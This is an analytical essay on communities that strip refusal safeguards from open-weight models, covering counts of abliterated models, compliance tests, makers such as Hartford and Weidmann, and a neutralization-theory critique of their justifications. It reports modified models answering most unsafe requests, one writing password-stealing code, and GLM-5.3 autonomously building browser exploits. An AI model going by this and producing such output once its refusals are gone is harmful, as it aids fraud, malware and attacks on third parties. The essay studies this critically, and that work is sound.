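# How communities that strip AI safeguards justify their work to themselves

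## Who removes safeguards from open models, and on what scale

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone can download such a model, run it offline on their own machine, and alter it. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen are among the best-known families. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning that the companies keep the weights and customers can use the models only through the companies' servers.

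Developers of both sorts train their models to refuse requests they judge harmful, such as requests for help making a bomb. A company that runs a model on its own servers can back up refusal by filtering messages or closing accounts. Nobody can do that for a downloaded copy, and its developer cannot see what people ask it. Refusal training also makes mistakes. Huo Jingnan, who reported WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) for the American broadcaster NPR, noted that some harmful requests get through, while users complain that chatbots turn down innocent ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

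Safeguard removal means altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing. People do this either by training the model further or by editing its weights directly, and the second method is called "abliteration". The neutral term for the result is a modified model. Those who produce them mostly say "uncensored", which supports their argument by implying that the original was censored. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center judged in *Guardrails Under Test* that guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models", which would make the release of a dangerous one impossible to reverse.

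People who remove safeguards from open models usually publish their work under consistent names, and some defend it in essays and interviews. Those defences may be good arguments, or they may be what sociologists call neutralization (excuses that let people break a rule they otherwise accept). The answer depends in part on who these people are and what they do.

### Counting the models

The fullest count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company 10a Labs. Its researchers searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything posted by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a model's files and usually a description called a model card. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the candidates and removed about 30%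 as false matches. That left 12,360 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, made up of 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models, and 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious.

Originals and copies mostly come from different people. A maker removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. A redistributor compresses that result so that it runs on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer, without further changing its refusal behavior. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed. Most makers (61%) published only one model, while 22 accounts produced 31% of the originals. Redistribution is more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the copies and the largest alone producing 36%.

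Even that figure probably understates the concentration. The largest account describes itself as a team, and the student developer who runs the third-largest claims to belong to the same team, so about 40% of the copies come from one loose group. Modified models are a sideline among the student's more than 26,000 conversions, but the second-largest account selected models whose names or descriptions contained words for uncensoring. 10a Labs saw no sign that makers and redistributors coordinate. The largest redistributor takes public requests, in around 3,000 discussions, and converts the models people ask for. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but other people have made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals.

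In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates safeguard removal and so opened it to people without specialist knowledge. Makers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. 10a Labs credits Heretic with the surge, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise, since makers used the tool for no models in October and 132 in November. But Heretic accounted for only a little over half of new models in early 2026, and the remaining 150 or so a month were still well above the old rate. Either other methods were spreading too, or some makers did not record the tool they had used, since 21% of the originals give no sign of the technique.

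10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, that use a modified model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots make up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software another 16%. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic existed and coincided with the growth of a registry that makes models easy to install. Ease of use seems to have driven the rise in applications more than the number of models available did.

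GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications, 25%, as explicitly malicious. This is the study's least reliable figure, because the category covers not only tools for hacking, fraud and malware but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include much that is merely tasteless. GPT-5 classed the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning that the software could serve legitimate or harmful ends. There was no category for harmless software, so the 75% figure doesn't show how many of these projects are innocent or suspect. Most of the applications are tiny. Together they had gathered about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, an average of about seven each.

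GPT-5 made all the classifications in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check them against human judgement or measure their error rate. The totals also count repositories, not distinct sets of weights. They exclude other hosting sites, private collections and models shared directly, which careful criminals would probably use.

Other totals differ because they count different things. The first large survey, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) by Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University, covered 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to September 2025, counting originals and copies together. Its search terms included "roleplay", so it will have included some models built for playing characters, whose refusals nobody had altered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, identified about 11,000 models using a classifier trained on a small sample.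 The journalists Huo and Chris Stokel-Walker relied on Hugging Face's own listings (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

| Source | Period | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original modified models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, copies included | 8,608 |
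| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models flagged by a classifier | About 11,000 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | Over 6,000 (about 600 in 2024) |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |

The modified models made up less than half of one per cent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face when Sokhansanj finished collecting data. Their 43.1 million recorded downloads were close to the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users, because someone who sets up a model on several machines is counted several times. The downloads were concentrated too, with five accounts serving 61% of them.

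### What a modified model does differently

Sokhansanj tested whether the models' behavior matches the labels on their web pages. The test put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and, for comparison, five unmodified ones. The requests covered fraud, disinformation, criminal instruction and the evasion of regulations, and nearly all were plain questions without trick wording. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in the 300 that Sokhansanj checked by hand, it agreed with the human verdict on compliance 99.7% of the time. 10a Labs' sorting task, which was much harder, had no such check.

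The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1%, from an earlier preprint.) Model size made no consistent difference, and some smaller models were as compliant as models several times larger. For requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero to over 75%. It rose least for requests inviting prejudice against groups, and Sokhansanj suggested that makers of modified models may care less about unlocking that.

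The averages call for some caution because the comparison group has only five models. One of them, a DeepSeek model whose original safeguards were weak, complied 39% of the time and raised the group's average. Partial answers counted as compliance. Sokhansanj also based some of the requests on Chinese rules on social stability, so "unsafe" in this test includes things that only one government objects to. The gap is large enough that the main result still holds, but compliance only measures whether a model will answer. It does not show that the answers were correct or that anyone could use them to do harm.

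In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, made a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran both versions through three public tests of refusal. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original scored about 90% on each test, while the modified version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic found no significant loss of ability in the modified version. Wright suggests reading Anthropic's warnings with care because it sells closed models that compete with open ones. However, the tests are public, and the result is consistent with Sokhansanj's.

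### The makers, the redistributors and the companies

The best-known maker of uncensored models is Eric Hartford, who creates the Dolphin family. 10a Labs found Dolphin models behind 499 (30%) of its 1,643 applications. Hartford's essay *Uncensored Models* is the closest thing the field has to a founding statement. Hartford first concedes that it is good for a public chatbot to refuse to explain how to make bombs or methamphetamine. He then argues that American popular culture is not the only culture, that refusals get in the way of legitimate work such as fiction, and that people should control what runs on their own machines. He also makes a more technical argument, that anyone who wants to give a model their own values has to start from one without somebody else's.

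Weidmann made Heretic, the tool that drew large numbers of people into removing safeguards. Others have continued the project since Weidmann died in late November 2026. Hartford conceded that refusals have their place, but Weidmann called them censorship and described AI models as tools for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann also objected to a small number of companies deciding what is acceptable, and worked to keep Heretic available in case hosting sites took modified models down.

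Most of the hobbyists around these two use pseudonyms and explain themselves, if at all, in a few lines on a model card. Some are specialists. One prolific maker works mainly on Chinese models, and another ran Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days. Heretic seems to have led a larger share of its users to keep making models, since about half stopped after one, compared with 69 to 75% of those who retrained models by hand. The redistributors are harder to classify because they remove nothing themselves and mostly convert what others ask for. Little is known about them. For example, the largest account calls itself a team, but Sokhansanj took it for a single person.

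Companies also sell access to models with their safeguards removed. Venice.ai, which offers 144 models through one service, commissioned a version of Dolphin from Hartford and reported that it refused 2.2% of the time. Community redistributors then made 73 repackaged copies of it, spreading it the same way as hobbyists' models.

Abliteration, a company in Palo Alto, is newer and more vocal. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that it was founded in 2025 and promises AI that "doesn't say no". Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security testers, content-moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder who gives only the name Devon says the purpose is to help defenders "move as fast as possible"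 by modelling what attackers do. In October 2026 the company released a cheaper model for "product owners and defenders", but its customers need not be defenders. Wright (2026) notes in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that the news site TechCrunch had got the company's AI to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

The company advertises AI that never says no, but its models will not write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Its disagreement with the large developers is therefore about where to set limits.

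### What they seem to want

No one appears to have surveyed the makers of modified models about their motives. 10a Labs worked from public repositories and did not try to identify anyone, so this account relies on the writing of a few prominent people and on applications others have built with modified models. An application shows what someone wanted to do with a model, but the model's maker may have wanted something else.

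Hartford's essay defends both novels with murderous characters and erotic roleplay, in which a user and a model act out a sexual story together. One reader replied that the talk of justice was a cover and that erotic roleplay was all Hartford really wanted. 10a Labs classed 92 of the applications, under 6%, as sexual or adult roleplay and storytelling, which gives that suspicion only weak support. But the general chatbots may well serve the same purpose, and the count misses private use.

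Security work is easier to document, with 257 cybersecurity tools in 10a Labs' collection, and the need behind it is real. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's defenders found that American models' guardrails hampered their response, so they turned to a Chinese open-weight model. This shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate defence, but it is weaker evidence for removing safeguards, because an open-weight model with its refusals intact may have been enough. Security is also where legitimate and criminal purposes look most alike. Stokel-Walker found a model on Hugging Face whose makers advertised it for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware.

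Research and curiosity overlap as motives for removing safeguards. Abliteration grew out of research by academics who wanted to know how refusal works inside a model. One of them, Andrew Arditi, told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn" over what followed. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, thinks modified models have legitimate uses in catching bad actors, and Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, thinks police might use them to simulate attacks. Hartford defends wanting to know how a bomb works without wanting to build one, and the last reason Hartford lists for making such models is "the lulz", internet slang for doing something because it is funny.

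The evidence for reputation as a motive is the most indirect. Nobody quoted in these accounts says they do it for standing, but a maker who publishes dozens of models under one name, on a site that displays likes and downloads, could earn some. The evidence for money is clearer. Hartford asks for donations on his profile, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded the work, as 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported. Venice.ai and Abliteration charge for access.

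Finally, crime is mostly an aim of the people who use the models. WYSU reported on a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls, and on a person in a chat room of Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives. Both are anecdotes, and the second rests on the person's own claim. But 10a Labs also found nine applications for generating malware, and one developer who had built two hacking tools on a Dolphin model. Hartford ends the essay by telling readers that they are responsible for whatever they do with the output.

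### Disapproved of, but mostly not illegal

Removing a model's safeguards is not in itself a crime in most places, though the law is better documented for the United States than elsewhere. Sokhansanj left American law out of the test requests in October 2025 because there were no relevant federal rules to test against. Nearly a year later, 商傳媒 reported that federal policy still did not require developers to build in safeguards, and that the government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release did not cover open ones. If developers have no duty to build in refusals, it is hard to see what duty a hobbyist breaks by removing them. China is stricter and regulates access to models stripped of their safeguards on its main domestic hosting site. Fraud and computer intrusion remain crimes everywhere, whatever software the offender used.

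Removing safeguards does not clearly break the rules of Hugging Face, where most of it happens. The site prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker points out that a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for any of those things.

The sociological term "deviant", as applied to makers of modified models, means that other people disapprove of what they do. The disapproval is strong and is sometimes expressed in criminal terms. After a demonstration of modified models for members of the House of Representatives in April 2026, Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, spoke of software available on "kind of the black market". The models and the tools for making them were on Hugging Face and GitHub, two of the most widely used sites in the software industry.

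## How people excuse what they half believe is wrong

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that most juvenile delinquents believe in roughly the same rules as everybody else, and break them with the help of justifications they have learned from other people. They called these justifications techniques of neutralization because each one neutralizes the guilt and disapproval that would normally hold someone back. Their account contradicted the leading explanation of the 1950s, which was that young offenders belonged to a subculture with its own morality, in which stealing and fighting counted as good.

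The theory applies to anyone who breaks a rule they partly believe in, so it may fit some makers of modified models, even though they are not juvenile delinquents and most of what they do is legal.

### How the theory works

Sykes and Matza had four reasons for doubting that delinquents live by a morality of their own. Many delinquents feel guilt or shame when caught, whereas a person who thought theft was right would feel indignant. Many admire honest people. They also distinguish people they may rob from people they may not, such as friends, which would be odd if they saw nothing wrong with robbery. And they grow up dependent on adults who condemn what they do, so they can't simply ignore that condemnation. Much of the evidence about guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders, and Sykes and Matza advised caution about it.

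If delinquents believe in the rules, something has to explain how they manage to break them. The explanation starts from the way people hold moral rules, which is nearly always with exceptions. Most people think killing is wrong but make an exception for soldiers in battle, and then withdraw it once the enemy has surrendered. The criminal law has its own exceptions, such as self-defence and insanity. A delinquent stretches them to cases that neither the law nor most other people would accept. The process has four steps:

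1. The person accepts the rule, at least in general.
2. A justification makes the rule seem not to apply on this occasion.
3. Guilt and the fear of disapproval lose their force, and the person acts.
4. Afterwards the person still believes in the rule and still feels like a decent human being.

A neutralization removes an obstacle but does not supply a motive. The person must already want to do the thing for some other reason, such as money or excitement.

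Sykes and Matza argued that excuses protect people from blame after they act, but their more original claim was that an excuse can also come first and make the act possible. The theory needs this claim to explain why people offend, and not only how they talk about it.

Sykes and Matza also noted that some rule-breakers fully believe they are in the right. Their examples were Jehovah's Witnesses, early Christian sects, nationalist movements in the colonies, and conscientious objectors in the two world wars. Such people feel like martyrs, not wrongdoers, when the authorities punish them. They have no guilt to neutralize, so the theory does not explain their behavior. A maker who sincerely thinks refusals are an imposition would belong in this group.

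### The techniques

Sykes and Matza described the first five techniques in the table, and later researchers added the others. The examples come from an imaginary passenger who rides a train without a ticket but believes that people should generally pay.

| Technique | The thought behind it | The passenger's version |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Something outside my control made me do it | "The ticket machine was broken." |
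| Denial of injury | It did no real harm | "The train was running anyway." |
| Denial of the victim | They deserved it, or there is nobody in particular to hurt | "That company has overcharged us for years." |
| Condemning the condemners | The people who object are hypocrites, or worse than I am | "The managers fiddle their expenses." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I owed it to somebody else | "My sister needed me." |
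| Necessity | I had no practical alternative | "Queueing would have cost me my job." |
| "Everyone does it" | Other people do the same or worse | "Half the carriage hasn't paid." |
| The ledger | My good deeds outweigh this one | "I pay every other day of the year." |
| Entitlement | I have a right to it | "My taxes built this railway." |

Denial of the victim, one of Sykes and Matza's five original techniques, also covers victims who are absent, unknown or "a vague abstraction", and are therefore easy to forget. This could apply to anyone who publishes files for strangers to use. The appeal to higher loyalties, another of the five, originally concerned small groups, such as a family or a gang. Sykes and Matza had in mind a boy who will not inform on a friend but still thinks that in principle people should obey the law. Later researchers extended the technique to appeals to moral principle,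 which makes it much harder to tell a delinquent from a conscientious objector.

Many people made the later additions, including William Minor, who added necessity in 1981, and Carl Klockars, who wrote about a professional dealer in stolen goods and added the ledger. Ljubicic (2018) points out in *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt* that the psychologist Albert Bandura also described a series of such devices, which he called moral disengagement. They include dehumanizing the victim and spreading responsibility among many people.

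*A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) sorts 1,251 different neutralizations, collected from academic and professional writing, into 12 techniques with 60 varieties. Its main division is between denying that the behavior was wrong and denying responsibility for it. A passenger who rides without paying and blames the ticket machine denies responsibility but accepts that people should pay. Saying that the train was running anyway concedes much less, because it denies that riding without paying was wrong.

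To test the scheme, Kaptein and van Helvoort asked nine academics and practitioners to sort 30 examples. The sorters chose the same variety as Kaptein and van Helvoort 85% of the time, so people can evidently agree on the kind of justification being used. But researchers already regarded every example as an excuse, so the test does not show that anyone could use the scheme to tell an excuse from a good argument. Almost any defence would fit one of the 60 varieties, and one of them, the claim that people may perceive the truth differently, is sometimes correct.

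### Evidence from hackers, pirates and activists

Nobody appears to have tested the theory on people who make modified models. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who break into computers or copy films and music, and of students who say they might do so.

College students who accept more neutralizations are also more willing to deface websites and compromise financial and government servers, at home or abroad. The link holds after controlling for differences in friends' behavior, computer skills, time spent online and sex. It is strongest for condemning the condemners and for entitlement. However, most students say they are unwilling to do such things. In results published in 2012, 13.2% were willing to deface a government official's website and 4.2% to take money from a bank's server. Students' answers also may not match what they would actually do.

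Bossler (2018), in *Examining the Impact of Deterrence*, surveyed 775 students at a large American university about similar attacks. The threat of official punishment made no significant difference to their willingness to take part, but informal deterrents, such as the disapproval of people they knew, did. This is consistent with disapproval being a large part of what holds people back. It supports the theory only indirectly, because disapproval could matter just as much to people who never make excuses.

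The results for piracy are weaker. Morris and Higgins (2009), in *Neutralizing Potential and Self-Reported Digital Piracy*, surveyed 585 undergraduates and found modest support for the theory after allowing for other explanations, such as poor self-control and learning from friends. Neutralization predicted willingness to illegally download a music CD, but not video. This difference is hard to explain with the theory, since the usual excuses (the company is rich, everyone does it) would apply equally well to both. Morris also applied the theory to malicious hacking in *Computer Hacking and the Techniques of Neutralization* (2012). Criminal law prohibits such hacking much more clearly than any rule prohibits removing safeguards.

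Manne (2026), in *To hack or not to hack, that is the ethical question*, describes a recent survey of more than 500 undergraduates, led by the University at Buffalo. Students interested in authorised security work also tended to be interested in illegal hacking and in activist hacking, which falls somewhere between the two. Lawrence Sanders, one of the researchers, thinks security experts may move into illegal hacking partly because they feel that past good behaviour justifies later lapses. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if some students simply liked all kinds of hacking.

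*I Did What I Believe Is Right* (DeTardo-Bora, Clark and Gardner, 2019) examined what offenders said unprompted, whereas surveys ask people to agree or disagree with excuses that a researcher has written. The study analysed over 13,000 words of public commentary by people who took part in operations against American targets between 2008 and 2013 under the name of Anonymous, a loose network of activist hackers. Of 384 passages, 238 (62%) contained a neutralization. In more than half of those 238, the speaker condemned the condemners, denied the victim or appealed to a higher moral principle.

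Several participants, however, described their actions as protest or civil disobedience. Someone who breaks a law in protest may be sincere, and would then resemble Sykes and Matza's conscientious objectors more than their delinquents. The 62% figure therefore depends on how the researchers classified political claims. The other 38% of passages contained no neutralization, even though the participants were talking in public about acts that others had condemned.

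The interviews in Turgeman-Goldschmidt (2008), *Meanings that Hackers Assign to their Being a Hacker*, are a more serious problem for the theory. In 1998 and 1999, Turgeman-Goldschmidt asked 54 self-defined Israeli hackers to tell their life stories, in interviews of about three hours each. All had committed computer offences, from copying software to breaking into other people's systems. Some of what they said fits the techniques well. Former hackers described their break-ins as pranks that did no damage. One interviewee felt "a moral commitment to screw Microsoft", and a sixteen-year-old who attacked systems belonging to groups such as Hamas and neo-Nazis claimed to be guarding the state.

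But Turgeman-Goldschmidt found no shame among the 54 hackers interviewed, and even those who had given up hacking for respectable jobs did not say they felt guilty about it. Their neutralizations may have worked perfectly, or they may never have thought hacking was wrong and so had nothing to neutralize. If both guilt and its absence count in the theory's favour, interviews like these cannot test it. Sykes and Matza's own test was how people react when the authorities catch them, but only six of the 54 had a criminal record. The sample also came largely through personal introductions, with 25 referred by other interviewees, so it may over-represent people who were comfortable with what they did.

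The same interviews show why motives should be separated from excuses. According to *Hackers' accounts* (2005), hacking was a new form of entertainment for these people. *Between hackers and white-collar offenders* contrasts their fun and curiosity with the economic gain that usually motivates white-collar criminals. "It was fun" explains why someone hacked but does not excuse it. Hartford's closing mention of "the lulz" is likewise a candid account of a motive but not much of a defence.

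Researchers disagree about which techniques hackers use. Hutchings, in *Hacking and Fraud*, notes that Turgeman-Goldschmidt found no evidence of hackers denying responsibility, while Walkley thought denial of responsibility was the best supported technique. Walkley had not tested the idea, so Turgeman-Goldschmidt's interviews should count for more. Support for the theory is mixed across cybercrime research, partly because some researchers combine all the techniques into one score and others test each separately. Kaptein and van Helvoort add that the techniques in the literature overlap, which may also help explain why the findings conflict.

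### Whether the excuse comes first

The theory's central problem, which better measurement would not solve, is that it is hard to tell whether excuses lead to the behavior or come afterward. Most of these researchers questioned people at one point in time, or studied what they had said about things they had already done. A student who pirates films and accepts the excuses for piracy may have started because of the excuses. The student may also have started because they wanted the films and picked up the excuses later, or learned both from the same friends. The survey answers would be the same in all three cases.

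Kaptein and van Helvoort report that Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes, who reviewed five decades of the research in 2005, saw the distinction between justifications before and after the act as the theory's most significant stumbling point. They doubted that it made sense to speak of neutralizing an act before committing it, and thought the theory was better suited to explaining why people keep breaking a rule or stop. On that reading, an excuse that someone invents after a first offence can still matter, because it makes the second one easier. Maruna and Copes also rejected the assumption that all excuses are bad and that offenders reform only by accepting complete responsibility.

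This version fits makers of modified models fairly well. Most of them stop after one model, so the question is why a minority continue. This version is also easier to study, because a researcher could compare what makers wrote after their first release with what they did next.

The best evidence that excuses affect later conduct comes from an experiment on office passwords. Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2019), in *Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, ran training sessions at the United Arab Emirates office of a multinational energy company, where many employees knew there was a password policy but used weak passwords anyway. The 87 employees who took part, out of 98, all learned about the policy, discussed their own passwords in small groups and saw a quick way to create a strong, memorable password. The 66 in the experimental group also heard rebuttals of eight common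 excuses, while the other 21 did not.

Afterwards the experimental group was less inclined than the comparison group to use five of the eight excuses, including necessity, denial of injury and condemning the condemners. It was also more inclined to use strong passwords, by a medium-sized margin. The groups did not differ significantly on entitlement or the two versions of "everyone does it", although the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. Three weeks later, 20 members of the experimental group answered the questions again, and the improvement had lasted for seven of the excuses and for the intention to use strong passwords.

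The experiment has weaknesses. Employees chose sessions that suited their schedules, so the groups were not random, though their answers beforehand were similar. The researchers measured intentions, not actual passwords. People who have just heard an instructor explain why an excuse is unacceptable may also be reluctant to endorse it on a form. Ljubicic gives some independent support, noting that treatment programmes that look for the justifications behind offenders' behavior have been effective. Still, the password experiment shows excuses and intentions changing together, which a single survey cannot show.

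The trainers answered the excuse that strong passwords take too long by showing people a fast method. They could do this because the excuse rested on a false factual belief. If strong passwords really had been unworkable, the right response would have been to change the policy. An instructor trying to rebut the makers of modified models would first have to find out which of their factual claims are true.

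### Hartford's essay, argument by argument

Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* is a good example because it contains several kinds of argument. It cannot show whether Hartford held these beliefs before modifying the models, because he wrote it after publishing several of them, when people kept asking how he had made them.

Hartford's opening concession about public chatbots fits the theory, because Hartford accepts the rule and then limits it. But a person with a carefully considered view may also limit a rule. For example, someone can believe that hospitals should stock morphine and corner shops should not, without making an excuse. Hartford's line between public services and other uses is weak, because anyone may download a published model and build a public service with it.

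Hartford then argues that models trained on ChatGPT's answers pick up American popular culture and a liberal political bias, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. This is better understood as a political argument about who should decide what a model will say than as an appeal to higher loyalties. It does not fit the original sense of that term, because Hartford sides with every group, including groups that oppose one another. It would fit the wider version that DeTardo-Bora and colleagues used, which includes moral principles. The argument also supports publishing the models, since people cannot choose between models that nobody has released.

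Hartford's argument is serious, but it has a gap. A devout Christian and a devout Muslim would probably both want a model that refused some things, though perhaps not the same things. Their disagreement is a reason to have many sets of refusals, but not obviously a reason to have none. In the same paragraph of the essay, Hartford calls anyone who pretends otherwise an ideologue and a dogmatist, which is a clear case of neutralization by condemning the condemners.

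The next arguments concern legitimate uses. Hartford's complaint that models refuse to help with violent novels does not fit any of the techniques comfortably. It is a factual claim that the rule gets in the way of harmless work, and anyone can test it by asking models for such help (the section on censorship takes up whether the problem is real). The defence of curiosity about bombs is closer to denial of injury. Hartford adds that the knowledge itself is not illegal, and for most curious people the defence is surely right. But it covers only the person who asks the question. Someone who publishes a model for everyone also has to consider the stranger who does want to build a bomb, and whose victims would be as distant and unknown as any that Sykes and Matza described.

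The claim to ownership is easy to classify but hard to judge. Hartford compares an AI model with a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, all of which do what their owner wants, and objects to a model that argues back. A researcher would probably classify this as entitlement, but that category doesn't distinguish people who have a right to do something from people who only say they do. The idea that people should control their own machines has a long history among programmers, which a later section examines. On its own, that idea justifies altering a model at home much better than it justifies publishing the result.

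Hartford's technical argument is that people who want to add their own values need a neutral model to start from. This is a claim about design, and it does not fit the theory at all. In making it, Hartford does not deny harm, blame anyone or plead a special case, and its truth does not depend on whether anyone has ever objected to safeguard removal.

Hartford's claim that a neutral model has to come first may well be false, or at least too strong. Makers can remove refusals by training a model further, which suggests that further training could also replace one set of refusals with another, without a neutral version in between. Starting from a neutral model might be easier or more reliable, but Hartford offers no evidence for this. One reader of the essay also asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer, and whether removing such answers would bias the model in another direction. Both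 objections concern the engineering proposal and have nothing to do with guilt.

Several shorter passages fit the techniques better. Hartford tells readers who are wholly opposed to uncensored models that they are not very interesting or nuanced people and should move along. This condemns the condemners without giving them an argument to answer. The remark that "Even Google knows this is inevitable" works like a denial of responsibility, because no one person seems to blame for something that will happen anyway. The closing line about users' responsibility also moves blame away from the maker, but it does so by saying the choice belongs to the user, while the delinquent Sykes and Matza described claims to have had no choice.

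On this reading, Hartford's essay contains some excuses, but its numbered arguments mostly defend the activity itself. The clearest neutralizations appear in the remarks about opponents and in the closing line. Another coder could reasonably classify the arguments about ownership or curiosity differently. Coders cannot use the theory to determine whether novelists really have this trouble with refusals, or whether making a model's values adjustable requires starting from a neutral one.

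### Telling an excuse from a reason

Calling an argument a neutralization does not refute it, because a belief can relieve someone's guilt and also be correct. The passenger's ticket machine may really have been broken. When Sykes and Matza discussed offenders who call the police corrupt, they said explicitly that they were less interested in whether the belief was true than in what it did for the person who held it. Five questions help to separate a belief's truth from its effect on the person who holds it, and the answers may differ for two makers who use the same words.

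1. **Does the speaker accept the rule?** Someone who rejects it has nothing to neutralize, and the argument should then be about the rule. Weidmann, who called refusals censorship, seems to have rejected it outright. Hartford accepts it for public services, which leaves more room for an excuse.

2. **Did the belief come before the act?** Posts from before a maker's first release would be good evidence, and essays written afterwards are poor evidence. The answer concerns the speaker's sincerity only, because people sometimes find a sound argument late.

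3. **Is its factual premise true?** The argument from fiction depends on models refusing to help novelists, and the argument from inevitability depends on others releasing equivalent models anyway. Both are open to investigation, whatever anyone's motives are.

4. **Does it cover publishing as well as private use?** Ownership and curiosity apply most clearly to one person with one computer. A maker who publishes also needs a reason for giving the model to people with other intentions. Hartford's argument about rival cultures at least tries to provide one.

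5. **Would the speaker stop if the argument failed?** Suppose a developer released a model that helped novelists with everything they asked and still refused to help with bombs. A maker who had acted only for the sake of fiction would have no further reason to modify it. One who went on regardless, and began to talk about freedom, would have shown that fiction was not the whole reason. This is suggestive and not conclusive, because people can have several good reasons at once. Hartford's claim to ownership would survive any such improvement, since even a perfectly judged refusal is still a machine declining to do what its owner asked.

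## "It is only a tool": denying harm and responsibility

Makers who deny causing harm or being to blame for it tend to make four claims: that a modified model is only a tool, that the information it gives is already public, that the user alone is responsible for misuse, and that someone else would have released the model anyway. Sykes and Matza would probably have classed the first two as denials of injury and the last two as denials of responsibility. Each claim also rests on a premise that its defenders rarely state, and recent evidence makes it possible to check some of these premises.

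### The neutral tool

Weidmann put the tool argument most bluntly, adding "That's it" after the "answering machine" remark to Stokel-Walker and telling WYSU that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". This is accurate but incomplete. The same modified model can help a novelist or a fraudster, and its maker doesn't know which of them will download it.

The "only a tool" argument assumes that people who supply a tool with good and bad uses share none of the blame for the bad ones. Few people believe this about all tools. Most shops will sell an adult a kitchen knife without asking why, but pharmacists require a prescription for morphine, and governments license explosives. These cases differ in how much damage one misuse can do and in whether the seller can spot a dangerous buyer. Calling a model a tool does not establish how it compares on either point.

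The knife is also a poor comparison because people who modify models do not build the tool. Alibaba or Google built it, and the modifier removed one part. A closer comparison is a person who removes the guards from power saws and gives the saws away. There can be good reasons for that, since guards sometimes obstruct skilled work, but most people would expect to hear them. The saw comparison does help the modifiers in one way, because the saw could already cut. The developer supplied the model's abilities, and the modifier only made them available to anyone by removing its refusals.

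Weidmann's other comparison, with a search engine, is weaker. The company that runs a search engine can drop pages from its results, keep records and respond to a court order, which nobody can do for a downloaded model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, counts refusal training among the protections that remain once the weights are public, so a maker who removes it takes away one of the few safeguards left. But people also read chemistry textbooks at home unsupervised, and few would want that to change, so the lack of supervision cannot be the whole objection.

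"Answering machine" is also an outdated description of the strongest open models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own (results summarised in Vonk, *Open weights, no brakes*, 2026). In one test, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, managed 56. One researcher then had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour supervising it. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. (Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.) GLM-5.3 did much more than answer questions, although a person still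 chose the target.

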